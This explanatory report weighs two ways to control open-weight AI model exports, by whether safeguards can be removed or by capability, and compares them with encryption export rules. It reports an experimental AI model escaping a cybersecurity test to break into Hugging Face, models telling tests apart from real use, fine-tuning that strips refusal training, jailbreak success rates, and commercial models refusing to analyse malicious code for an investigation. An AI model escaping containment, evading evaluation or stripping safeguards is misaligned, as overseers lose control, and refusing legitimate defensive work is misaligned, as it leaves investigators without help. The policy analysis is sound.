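# Should open model weights be controlled by whether their safeguards can be removed?

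## What would it mean to control a model by its safeguards or by its capabilities?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone may download, run and alter. Governments already restrict the export of many goods, programs and designs that have both civilian and military uses, and some open-weight models may belong under similar restrictions. Export rules for encryption release mass-market products from control if they meet several conditions, one of which is that the user cannot easily change the cryptography. One possible rule for AI would similarly release a model from control if users cannot remove the safeguards its developer added. The main alternative would control a model based on what it can do without those safeguards.

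### Weights, open release and safeguards

A language model has an architecture, which is a fixed plan of calculations, and weights, which are the learned numbers used in those calculations. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Most of the model's value comes from this process. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are a large file that costs almost nothing to copy.

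Developers of closed models either let nobody outside the company use them or offer them through an app or programming interface, where users send requests to the company's computers and get back only the answers. Open-weight developers post the weights themselves. People often loosely call these models "open source". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, keeps that term for releases that include the training data and code, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the information about data that the standard definition of open source requires. The missing data matters little for export control, because anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model, and needs the data only to rebuild it from scratch.

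Nobody can recall released weights. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can find the file elsewhere, and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Licence terms offer limited protection. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited. A government that wants to control an open-weight model therefore has to decide before the developer releases the weights.

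A safeguard is anything added to stop a model from being used for harm, and its location matters. Some safeguards are inside the weights. The most common of these is refusal training, in which the developer uses feedback that rewards the model for declining harmful requests. This changes how the model responds, usually without erasing the knowledge it would need to answer. Developers can also target that knowledge by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, or by using "unlearning" algorithms that try to suppress the knowledge after training.

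Other safeguards run on the computers of whoever hosts the model. The host can filter each request and answer, monitor for signs of misuse across a user's conversations, and ban accounts. These safeguards are not in the weights, so even if a company filters requests and answers on its own website, someone who downloads its weights doesn't get those filters.

Safeguards inside the weights are copied along with the file, but anyone who has the file can also undo them by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, at a small fraction of the original cost. Small firms and researchers use it to adapt open-weight models to minority languages or medical note-taking, and it is a large part of what makes such models worth having. Fine-tuning on examples of a model complying with harmful requests can reverse refusal training. Özcan and colleagues also cite research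 in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards through changes that looked harmless. So a developer cannot simply permit useful changes and forbid harmful ones.

Removing a safeguard is different from getting around one with a "jailbreak", a prompt that tricks a model into complying without changing its weights. Jailbreaks can work on closed models too, but the host can respond by patching the weakness or banning the user. Nobody can do that for a modified copy on a private machine.

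Strong safeguards can also hinder people with good intentions. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried commercial American models for its investigation, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

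### How export control works

A government that controls exports keeps a control list of items that nobody may send abroad without a licence. The UK government's *UK strategic export controls*, for example, describes a list that covers military items and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The list includes software and technical information as well as physical goods, and exporting a listed item without the right licence is a crime. The government can also require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows or learns of a worrying use, such as a weapons programme. Licensing of this kind works best when the exporter can say who the recipient is, which someone who posts a file for anyone to download cannot do.

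Lists also contain notes that narrow them, and a note "releases" whatever it removes from control. In the list that Global Affairs Canada publishes, a general note controls the technology required to make listed goods but releases technology in the public domain and basic scientific research. The Cryptography Note, which contains the condition about changes by the user, similarly releases mass-market encryption.

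In the United States, a broader rule called the published exclusion takes public information out of export control. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the online text of the regulation, unclassified technology and software fall outside the controls once someone has made them available to the public with no restriction on passing them on. Posting them on an open website is enough. There are two exceptions. Files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame stay under control even when they are online. Encryption software must meet extra conditions before it falls outside the controls. *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the US controls, gives the example of a free phone app. Its maker must classify the app as a mass-market product before free availability can take it out of the regulations.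 For public source code, an email notification is enough.

Adding a model to the list might achieve nothing if the exclusion let its developer escape control by posting the weights. If weights count as software or technology, a US control on openly posted models would probably need its own exception to the exclusion.

Most of these national lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees on what to control. It began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, the Cold War export control body. Members decide by consensus and maintain two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods and technologies, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page. Neither list has legal force by itself. Each member writes the entries into its own law and decides every licence itself. Members remove entries as well as add them. In December 2025, they removed certain temperature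 sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer thought had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

Wassenaar's membership seriously limits its use for controlling model weights. Adding an entry for them would need the agreement of Russia, which is a member. The entry would also not bind China, a non-member whose companies release the strongest open-weight models.

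### The two criteria

Under a **modifiability criterion**, a model needs a licence if users can remove its safeguards and is otherwise uncontrolled.

Under a **capability criterion**, control depends on what a competent user can get a model to do with its safeguards removed. Measuring this requires elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to draw out the model's best performance. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, attributes much of the danger to the software around a model, which can turn a chatbot into an agent that runs code and acts on its own. A tester who only asks the model questions, without that software, will underestimate what it can do.

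Danger and removability both come in degrees, but treating each as a yes-or-no matter shows where the criteria conflict.

| | Users can remove the safeguards | Users cannot remove the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous ability present** | GLM-5.3, a downloadable model that can build working cyberattacks. *Both criteria: control.* | Claude Mythos Preview, a model with similar skills whose weights Anthropic keeps. *Modifiability: release. Capability: control.* |
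| **Dangerous ability absent** | gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model that stayed below its developer's danger thresholds. *Modifiability: control. Capability: release.* | A shop's simple customer-service chatbot, running on a host's computers. *Both criteria: release.* |

GLM-5.3 is the easy case because both its capabilities and its safeguards raise concern. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can build complete cyber exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Z.ai's own view of the model's abilities was similar. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed the weights by two weeks because of the model's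 hacking skill. Z.ai planned to respond to that capability by using the time to test and strengthen its safety and security controls.

The two criteria give different results for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave access to trusted cyber defenders but kept the weights, so users cannot alter the model. The modifiability criterion would allow its release through hosted access, although Fasano and colleagues describe it as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits autonomously. This result has some justification, because a host can watch for misuse and cut people off. But it holds only while Anthropic keeps the weights secure. If a thief copied them, the criterion would give the opposite result, even though the model's capabilities had not changed. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

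A downloadable model that fits the same cell is harder to name. Its safeguards would have to keep working even though users can change any of its weights, and Bengio and colleagues see fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard open weights.

The other disagreement is over gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Bengio and colleagues write that OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models as a malicious user might, and reported that the altered versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. This was the developer's own test, and its result is reliable only if the fine-tuning was a good enough imitation of an attack. If the result was right, the capability criterion would allow the model's release, while the modifiability criterion would control it merely because users can retrain it. Many ordinary open-weight models are in this position. Controlling them would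 burden the researchers and small firms that cannot afford to train their own.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a composite index as of 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the open-weight models with 337, against 368 for the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A publicly available closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models. Both figures exclude unreleased closed models. The gap looks wider in hacking, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. That gap may be narrowing. In July 2026 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, put it at 4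 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

### Where the hazard lies and what a rule can test

Choosing between the two criteria raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is the factual question of whether the danger, when someone removes a model's safeguards and causes harm, came from the removal or from capabilities already in the weights. The second is what a rule can test in practice, which depends on what an exporter or licensing officer can establish before release, at a tolerable cost and consistently enough that two officers would reach the same answer.

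A rule can test for something other than the hazard it is meant to prevent. Drink-driving laws aim at impaired driving but test the alcohol in a driver's blood, because the police can measure it at the roadside and it tracks impairment fairly well. Similarly, a regulator might believe that the hazard lies entirely in capability and still prefer to test modifiability, if that were easier to check and tracked the danger closely enough. Capability is hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. Modifiability is also hard to test, because a team's failure to remove a safeguard shows only that this team could not do it with its budget. Evidence that the hazard lies in capability is therefore a reason to favour the capability criterion, but it does not settle the choice of rule, because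 the rule also needs a test that someone can run before the weights are released.

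## What does the encryption rule say about changes by the user?

Since around 2000, officials applying the Cryptography Note have had to decide whether users can easily change a product's encryption. The Note is therefore a working example of a test that can be run before export. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments control it because criminals and hostile states can use it too. Canada's official reason is that cryptography could undermine national and international security, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Export permits for cryptographic items*.

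### What the list controls and what the Note releases

The UK government's current *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) covers encryption mainly in entry 5A002, which applies to items that use strong enough cryptography to keep data confidential. For a "symmetric" algorithm, which uses the same key to scramble and unscramble data, the threshold is a key longer than 56 bits. Current standards use at least 128 bits, so practically all modern encryption exceeds the threshold. Entry 5D002 covers software that does the same job. Both entries exclude some uses, including digital signatures, copy protection and encryption that works only for banking.

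The encryption rule starts with a test of what an item can do. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security), controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" to encrypt information, not for any ideas the code might convey. A user's freedom to change a product never brings it under these controls by itself. Anyone may rewrite an open-source calculator, and it stays off the encryption list as long as it doesn't encrypt anything. A modifiability criterion for AI models would be stricter, because the encryption rule applies its condition on changes only to items that already have the controlled capability.

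The Cryptography Note then releases items that meet all four conditions in its paragraph a:

1. The public can buy the item from stock, without restriction, in a shop or by post, telephone or internet.
2. "The cryptographic functionality cannot easily be changed by the user".
3. The user can install it without substantial further support from the supplier.
4. The exporter will give the authorities details on request, so that they can check the other three conditions.

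The rule's wording is nearly the same wherever governments use the Wassenaar list. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Part 2—“Information Security”* repeats it almost word for word, even though China is not a Wassenaar member.

A smartphone, for example, encrypts messages and stored files with keys well over 56 bits, so it falls under the main entry unless the Note exempts it. The UK government's *Notice to exporters 2018/07* (2018) explains how British officials read each of the Note's conditions. For the first, the seller must not pick and choose between buyers, and the product must interest a wide range of people and businesses. Products that interest only lawyers, healthcare professionals or telecoms engineers generally fail, although a general-purpose tablet marketed to healthcare professionals can pass. The buyer must also be able to find out the price and main functions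 without consulting the seller. Neither a high price nor a choice of standard options, such as the amount of memory in a laptop, is necessarily a problem. The notice compares choosing such options to choosing the colour of a car. Real customisation, which it compares to ordering a specially designed engine, normally fails.

For the third condition, the "user" is an ordinary member of the public, not someone in a large company's IT department. The supplier may offer a helpline, but a product fails the condition if it needs special cooling or a technician sent by the supplier.

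A smartphone easily meets the Note's conditions, because shops sell it to anyone, its owner sets it up at home, and its settings don't let the owner rewrite the encryption. The UK government lists consumer smartphones, games consoles, home broadband routers and general-purpose operating systems among the items that the Note commonly releases. A released product can still need a licence under another entry or because of a worrying end use. In the United States, a released phone moves to a separate mass-market category, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) allowed products in that category to go to most destinations without a licence after a review.

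The phone's release can also extend to a larger product that contains it. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a car whose only strong encryption comes from a built-in mobile phone that qualifies under the Note. The phone would not fall under the main entry if exported separately, so it does not bring the car under that entry either.

Paragraph b of the Note covers parts, such as Wi-Fi chips that a phone maker buys from another country, which contain encryption but aren't sold in shops. Under the UK government's text, a hardware component, or the software already built into one, can be exempt from the controls if its maker designed it for an existing product that qualifies under paragraph a. Security must not be the part's primary function, and the part must not change the product's cryptography or add to it. Its features must be fixed and not made to a customer's specification,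 and the exporter must again supply details on request. A Wi-Fi chip for an existing tablet can meet these conditions because its main job is wireless communication, but a co-processor that exists to speed up encryption cannot.

### Which changes by the user matter

The second condition leaves a lot to the word "easily". The UK government interprets it mainly through examples of what a user can and cannot be able to do:

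| What the user can do to the cryptography | Does the product normally meet the condition? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes |
| Choose from a preset list of algorithms and key sizes | Yes |
| Turn it on or off | Yes |
| Edit, add or remove algorithms, for example by changing the source code | No |
| Pass the work to an outside device, such as a hardware security module | No |

The notice allows a user to choose from a preset list, however easy the choice is, so the effort a change takes is not what separates the passing cases from the failing ones. The choice is probably allowed because every option on the list was already in the product when the exporter classified it. A user who can add an algorithm, or connect a device that does the encrypting, can end up with cryptography that the exporter never described.

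The UK government considers source code, the form of a program that people write and read, generally unlikely to meet the condition because the end user can change it so easily. Compiled programs, the form that a computer runs, are harder to alter, but a skilled engineer can still do it. The condition evidently allows for this to some extent, since otherwise hardly any software would meet it. However, the notice doesn't specify how much time, money or skill a change must take to no longer count as easy.

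Officials can still apply the condition fairly easily, because they can judge a product largely from its documents. British record-keeping rules for certain encryption products, as originally made, require exporters to keep details of any measures that stop users from modifying the algorithm, the key length or how the product manages its keys. Exporters must also record any programming interfaces that give access to the cryptography. In 2000, American officials could also ask to see the source code of certain products, according to *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000), official guidance on that year's rules. None of these requirements involves hiring a team to test the product's protections by attacking it.

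Governments have reused the condition elsewhere in the encryption entries. For instance, the UK government's list has a separate release for internet-connected household and industrial devices. Two of its requirements are that the user cannot easily change the cryptography and that the device uses only published or commercial cryptographic standards. One of the releases for smart cards similarly requires that nobody can reprogram the card for any other use.

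### What the condition guards against

Neither the control list nor the British notice gives a reason for the condition. Its most plausible purpose is to stop users from turning a cryptographic product that officials have cleared into a different one that they have not. Several official documents support this inference.

The best evidence is the 1996 American rule, which predates the Note and has a stricter version of the same condition. The Bureau of Export Administration reviewed each mass-market encryption program once before releasing it. The review ordinarily took fifteen working days, but could take seven if the program used one or both of two named algorithms with keys of no more than 40 bits, which is weak encryption. To qualify for the faster review, the program also had to prevent the user, or any other program, from altering the encryption mechanism or the range of possible keys.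 The exporter had to state how the software's design prevented this, and had to encrypt a sample text from the government so that officials could confirm that the program used the algorithms correctly.

The condition makes sense as part of that procedure. The government was willing to decide quickly because it knew exactly which weak encryption it was releasing. If a customer could have replaced the 40-bit key with a 128-bit one, officials would have learned nothing from the sample text about the program that people abroad would actually use. Exporters of source code similarly had to state whether they had deleted the encryption, or supplied it only in compiled form with the connections to it hidden.

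The guidance of 2000 describes the same worry about products with an "open cryptographic interface", which lets customers add their own encryption without the manufacturer's help. *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* calls this an "open door" for encryption that nobody has authenticated for use with the product. A manufacturer could close the interface by, for example, making the product accept only encryption modules with a valid digital signature.

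The UK government also requires a new determination if the manufacturer changes a product's cryptographic functionality. If a new component alters a phone's cryptography, the whole phone must be assessed again under paragraph a. Similarly, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Identifying Encryption Items* allowed the continued use of earlier American clearances only if the cryptographic functionality stayed the same.

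The history of the Note fits this reading less neatly. The Note originally had a key-length limit of 64 bits, which the ban on changes helped to enforce. In 2002 the United States opened its mass-market category to products with longer keys, as the Bureau of Industry and Security announced, and the current British text has no upper limit either. The condition on changes remains, but it can no longer serve to keep encryption weak. Its remaining use is probably to ensure that officials know which cryptography is in circulation, since a home-made or secret algorithm may matter more to an intelligence agency than another copy of a published one.

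On any of these readings, the condition does not protect a restraint on harmful use. If it did, it would be strange to allow an off switch, since a misuser would want to turn the safeguard off. Turning off encryption leaves the user with less of the capability that governments control, whereas turning off an AI model's refusal training gives the user more of the dangerous capability.

American regulators once wrote a rule to protect a restraint. In 1996 they wanted companies to build "key recovery" into encryption products, so that officials with legal authority could obtain the keys and read the data without the user's knowledge. Key recovery left the encryption working but made it less useful to criminals, who therefore had a motive to remove the feature. The Bureau of Export Administration required key-recovery products to resist attempts to disable or get around the feature, and to refuse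 to work with other products whose recovery feature someone had disabled. That requirement is a much better precedent for tamper-resistant safeguards than the Cryptography Note is. It does not seem to have remained central to policy, since *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* lists the three principles of the approach announced in 1999 as technical review before sale, reporting after export, and review of some sales to foreign governments.

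### How open-source encryption leaves control

Most open-source encryption is free of export control, even though it is the easiest kind to modify. A typical example is an encryption library, which is code that programmers build into their own software instead of writing the encryption themselves. The software entry covers the library because its keys are long enough. The Cryptography Note does not release it from control, because anyone who downloads the source code can edit the algorithms.

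In the UK it can leave by another route. The UK government notes that open-source libraries are often free of control in their own right, for example under the General Software Note. This note applies across the whole dual-use list and releases software in the public domain, which in export control means software that anyone may obtain and pass on. It has no condition about changes by the user. (The General Software Note has a separate release for mass-market software, but that one does not extend to encryption, which has to satisfy the Cryptography Note instead.)

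American law has a similar effect through its exclusion for published code. According to *Non-Standard Cryptography*, guidance from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many large open-source projects, encryption source code falls outside the export regulations if it is publicly available and uses standard cryptography. The compiled version then falls outside them too.

Public encryption source code now requires an email to the Bureau of Industry and Security and the National Security Agency only if it uses "non-standard" cryptography. The email must contain the code's web address or a copy of the code. "Non-standard" covers proprietary or unpublished methods, such as an algorithm that no recognised standards body has approved and nobody has otherwise published. The Linux Foundation points out that such methods are rare in open-source projects, because publishing the code also publishes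 the method. Before 2021, public encryption source code generally required the email. A Bureau guidance page still describes that requirement, but *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements*, a law firm's summary of the change, confirms that it now applies only to non-standard cryptography.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) extended similar treatment to free mass-market programs, reasoning that any end user could already download them.

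A product can be controlled even if the library inside it is not. Suppose a company builds the library into a specialised security appliance for telephone networks. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats the appliance as a new item, which the company must classify as a whole, and the UK government also classifies each product as a standalone item. The appliance is too specialised for the Cryptography Note and its own code is not public, so it may well need a licence, even though its foreign customers can download the same encryption for free.

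This limits how far the encryption rule can serve as a precedent for controlling open-weight models on the grounds that users can change them. Source code normally fails the Note's second condition, which supporters of such control might cite, but failing it has little consequence for published code. The condition matters mainly for products whose makers keep the code private, where it separates an ordinary phone or operating system from a product that invites customers to insert their own encryption.

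### Encryption that only works with a key from the manufacturer

Manufacturers sometimes ship equipment with encryption built in but switched off, and sell the customer a licence key to turn it on. Export rules call this unlocking step "cryptographic activation". According to *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers*, the United States in 2000 treated such "dormant" encryption as present, and controlled both the product that contained it and whatever the customer needed to enable it.

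The encryption entry in the UK government's current control list covers any function that "is usable or can be made usable". It exempts functions that nobody has activated, but only if secure cryptographic activation is the sole way to turn them on. A dormant function therefore counts as present by default, and the exporter has to show that it qualifies for the exemption. The authorities can demand details of the product to check this. The United States has the same exemption. Before a change agreed at Wassenaar in 2016, a separate note exempted products with locked encryption, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says that moving this exemption into the main entry did not alter its scope.

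The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cryptographic Activation* has two main requirements for the mechanism that turns on an item's encryption. The manufacturer must have built the mechanism, and it must be unique to one copy of the item or to one customer. Examples include a licence key based on a device's serial number and a digitally signed certificate. If the mechanism is not secure, the item is controlled from the start. The Bureau does not specify how hard a mechanism must be to break to count as secure.

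Suppose a manufacturer sells telecoms companies a router with its encryption for customers' traffic locked. The Cryptography Note does not release the router, because it interests only specialists and needs engineers to install it. But if the lock is secure and each licence key opens only one router, the manufacturer can export the router as though the locked encryption were not there. (The router may still encrypt its own administrative messages, since the list has a separate release for routers that use standard encryption only for administration and maintenance.) The licence key, however, is itself controlled as a "cryptographic activation token", because it turns an uncontrolled router into a controlled one. Once the customer enters the key, the router is controlled too, and sending it on to a third country may need a licence.

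If the manufacturer had used a single code for every router, and somebody had posted it online, the code would not be unique to one device or one customer. The router would then be controlled when it left the factory, even if the buyer never typed the code in. A home router that meets the Cryptography Note, however, would be released even with its encryption running, so locking the encryption gains the manufacturer nothing under this entry.

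The activation rule is a closer parallel than the Cryptography Note to an AI model whose dangerous abilities are hidden behind refusals. The Note's condition is about what a user could turn a product into, while the activation rule is about what the product already contains and whether a barrier in front of it is good enough for officials to disregard it. A model that can build cyberattacks but has been trained to refuse still contains that ability when the developer posts the file, much as a router already contains its encryption when it leaves the factory.

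Refusal training would clearly fail the activation test. It has no key, and the developer can't control who gets past the refusals. Every downloaded copy of the weights is identical, so a fine-tuning recipe that removes the refusals from one copy works on all of them, just as a single code would work on every router. Anyone who has used the recipe can post the altered model for others. Hosted access is the nearest thing in AI to a secure activation mechanism. Anthropic chose which cyber defenders could use Claude Mythos Preview, roughly as a router manufacturer decides who gets a licence key.

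An AI rule built on this precedent would judge a model by everything it can do, including what it normally refuses to do, unless the developer could show that nobody else could unlock it. This is nearly the opposite of a rule that starts from a model's safeguards and ignores its capabilities.

The parallel is weak in one respect. The router's encryption is complete before the customer buys the key, and the manufacturer can document exactly what it does. Fine-tuning is a form of training, so it can teach a model new things as well as remove its refusals. A user who fine-tunes a model on specialist data about viruses may be adding knowledge that the developer never put there. That user is making a different product, which is apparently what the Cryptography Note's condition was meant to prevent. The choice of precedent therefore depends partly on how much of a modified model's dangerous ability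 was in the original weights.

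## Was mass-market encryption released because it was harmless or because it was everywhere?

The Cryptography Note sets conditions for releasing mass-market encryption but gives no reason for releasing it. The release is a good precedent only for things to which the same reason applies. Few people used encryption in the mid-1990s, when an expert committee advised the US government to relax its controls, and American officials still described strong encryption as a danger after they had released most of it. The record therefore doesn't support the explanation that mass-market encryption was harmless because it was already everywhere.

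### How governments dropped the key limits

Before 1983, American companies needed a separate State Department licence for each export of encryption, which the government classed as a munition. The National Research Council describes what followed in *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of its study of American encryption policy. In 1990 officials began moving mass-market software that encrypted data to the Commerce Department's more lenient list, case by case. In 1992 they agreed with a trade association to include the 40-bit programs that later qualified for the seven-day review. The Council found no analytical basis for the number 40 and thought it was most likely a political compromise. In January 1996 a student broke a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 computer.

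Wassenaar's rules were looser at first, when the General Software Note exempted mass-market software from control, including encryption programs with keys of any length. The United States excluded encryption from the exemption in its own version of the note, and New Zealand followed its lead for a time, according to *New Zealand's Crypto Controls*, a 1999 mailing-list post.

In December 1998 the members moved encryption from the General Software Note to a new Cryptography Note with a 64-bit limit. Governments now had to control mass-market software with encryption above that limit, which they had previously been free to exempt. The new note also loosened controls on mass-market hardware, which the older note had never covered.

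Governments described the same deal in opposite ways. William Reinsch of the US Bureau of Export Administration said that it closed "a significant loophole", in a speech excerpted in *Reinsch On Crypto/Wassenaar* (Young, 1998). Germany's economics ministry announced that the members had relaxed the controls, in a press release translated in *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (Kuner, 1998). The Internet Architecture Board, which helps oversee internet standards, agreed with Reinsch that the deal was a restriction and deplored it in *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (IAB, 1998).

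The 64-bit limit would lapse after two years unless every member agreed to renew it, as Canada's Department of Foreign Affairs and International Trade explained in *Export Controls on Cryptographic Goods* (1998). Any one government could therefore end the limit by refusing to renew it, without showing that longer keys were safe. Canada planned a general permit for mass-market software with keys of up to 128 bits.

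The members agreed to remove the limit some time after October 2000, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002). They don't seem to have publicly explained why. The statement from their meeting at the start of December 2000, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Wassenaar Agreement Meeting* (2000), mentions only unspecified changes to the lists, meant to keep pace with technology "while maintaining security interests", so the reasons have to come from national governments and their advisers.

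The United States had already loosened its own rules considerably by then. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect that January, companies could sell encryption of any strength to almost any private buyer abroad after a technical review. They could also sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments. Officials classified products as retail based on their sales volume and distribution, as well as their functions and whether customers could modify them. By the end of September, officials had reviewed 1,077 items with strong encryption and classified 65% of them as retail, according to the Bureau's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). So when the United States extended mass-market treatment to longer keys in June 2002, companies could probably already export many of the products concerned.

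Documents from these years repeatedly give four reasons for relaxing the controls: nobody could contain encryption, foreign companies sold it anyway, it protected its users, and releasing it would do little further harm. These reasons support different conclusions, though people often conflate them.

### Whether anyone could contain it

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which includes the chapter on export controls, makes the fullest case that governments could not contain encryption. Its committee concluded that widespread private use was "inevitable in the long run". A disk containing an encryption program looks like any other disk, the program can be sent across a border over a telephone line, and a single copy taken abroad can be duplicated any number of times. The Council noted that the hostile states American intelligence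 most wanted to listen to were also the most likely to pirate American software.

In 1993 William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, said it would be "impractical" to control ordinary computers likely to be sold in mass retail markets. The National Research Council quoted him and thought the same reasoning applied to products with encryption.

Still, the committee judged that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption to a "nontrivial" extent, because American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales and few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose products. Controls could delay products, though they could not stop knowledge from spreading. The committee therefore recommended relaxing the controls progressively without abolishing them, partly to "buy time" for the security agencies to adjust.

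The National Research Council also distinguished between encryption that people could get and encryption that they used. Probably hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download a strong encryption program from the internet. Such programs worried its committee less than encryption built into popular software, because a separate security program is a nuisance to use and companies prefer products that an established vendor supports. In 1996, encryption was everywhere only in the sense that a determined person could find it. Most of the messages that American intelligence intercepted may well have been unencrypted, since supporters of the export controls cited the large unencrypted share as proof that the controls worked. Letting the big software companies export strong encryption was likely to make it common.

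The American government was reluctant to say that it couldn't stop encryption from spreading. As late as 2001, the Bureau of Export Administration told Congress that the controls could be "very effective", because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography. It conceded that officials had trouble detecting some transfers over the internet and could enforce controls more easily on proprietary encryption than on open-source code. One company had commented that controls on internet sales were unenforceable because sellers couldn't verify who was buying.

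### Whether foreign companies sold the same thing

If foreign companies sold equivalent products, American controls would reduce American companies' sales without keeping encryption from foreign buyers. The best-known evidence came from Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. They updated a running survey by asking on specialist mailing lists and searching the web, and found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than DES, the American 56-bit standard. The researchers judged foreign products to be comparable in quality to American ones on average.

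These numbers show that foreign buyers had alternatives, but they are weaker evidence of what those buyers chose, because a count gives a program with a dozen customers the same weight as one with a million. Americans for Computer Privacy, one of the groups the government consulted on encryption policy, also helped pay for the survey. A National Research Council committee had examined material from an earlier edition and was not impressed by many of the products. At that time, the surveyors had brochures for all of the more than 800 American and foreign products on their list, but physical copies of fewer than a tenth. Even the brochures and manuals revealed basic mistakes, such as a British product that accepted keys one character long, though the committee had no reason to think that American security products were better on average. The committee also cited a study by the Commerce Department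 and the National Security Agency, published in January 1996, which found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption.

One company shows the commercial harm more clearly than the totals do. Hoffman and colleagues reproduce a government advisory committee's account of Brokat, a German firm that entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market, though it had barely existed four years earlier. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so American companies were losing sales of banking software as well as encryption.

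The Export Administration Act, as published by Justia, generally barred the president from controlling goods that were freely available abroad, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality, if that availability made the controls ineffective. In November 1996, President Clinton exempted encryption from that rule. His order, quoted by the Bureau of Export Administration, declared that encryption exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign sources. The commerce secretary could consider foreign products but did not have to.

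So the US government had expressly refused to treat foreign availability as decisive, but it was persuaded by an argument about competition. When the European Union prepared to let encryption move freely among its members and several other countries, the administration promised that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage. According to *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers*, the October 2000 rule kept that promise by opening the same markets to most American products. A government can match a competitor's rules without believing that the product is safe.

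### What encryption did for its users

The National Research Council committee argued for relaxing controls mainly because encryption does a great deal of good. It concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages, and it rejected the idea that privacy and security were opposed. Encryption that protects trade secrets also prevents economic espionage, a crime the police would otherwise have to investigate. Encryption that protects banks and power grids from intruders directly serves national security.

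Export controls were undermining these benefits inside the United States, where no law limited the encryption people could use. Companies didn't want the expense of selling two versions of each product, so they often sold Americans the weak export version. Netscape offered both, but its downloadable browser had weak encryption because foreigners could download it too. The National Research Council found that far more Americans used that version than the stronger one sold in a box.

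The exemption for banks is the clearest case of a release based on benefit. American rules had long treated encryption of any strength leniently if the product was only for banking or money transactions. The Council attributed this to the security agencies' own view that the world's financial system deserved strong protection. That reason did not depend on how common such products were or whether criminals could get them elsewhere.

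Later government statements gave the same reason more briefly. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Public Statement* (1998) said the members had modernised the encryption controls to keep pace with technology and electronic commerce. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that its 2002 rule would promote privacy and secure commerce, help to protect critical infrastructure, and keep American companies competitive.

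### How much harm remained

None of these documents calls strong encryption harmless. Governments could argue that the encryption they released was harmless only while they limited key lengths, because they could assume that their intelligence agencies would still be able to read messages encrypted with, for example, 40-bit keys. Once governments removed the limits, they were releasing products that their agencies might never break.

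The National Research Council argued instead that much of the harm would happen anyway. American intelligence would probably lose some of its ability to read foreign communications in the long run, whatever the export rules were. Relaxing the rules would make some of that loss happen sooner, but the committee accepted this harm because it thought the benefits were worth "the short-term risk". The Bureau of Export Administration warned more bluntly in 2001 that encryption could conceal the communications of terrorists and drug smugglers.

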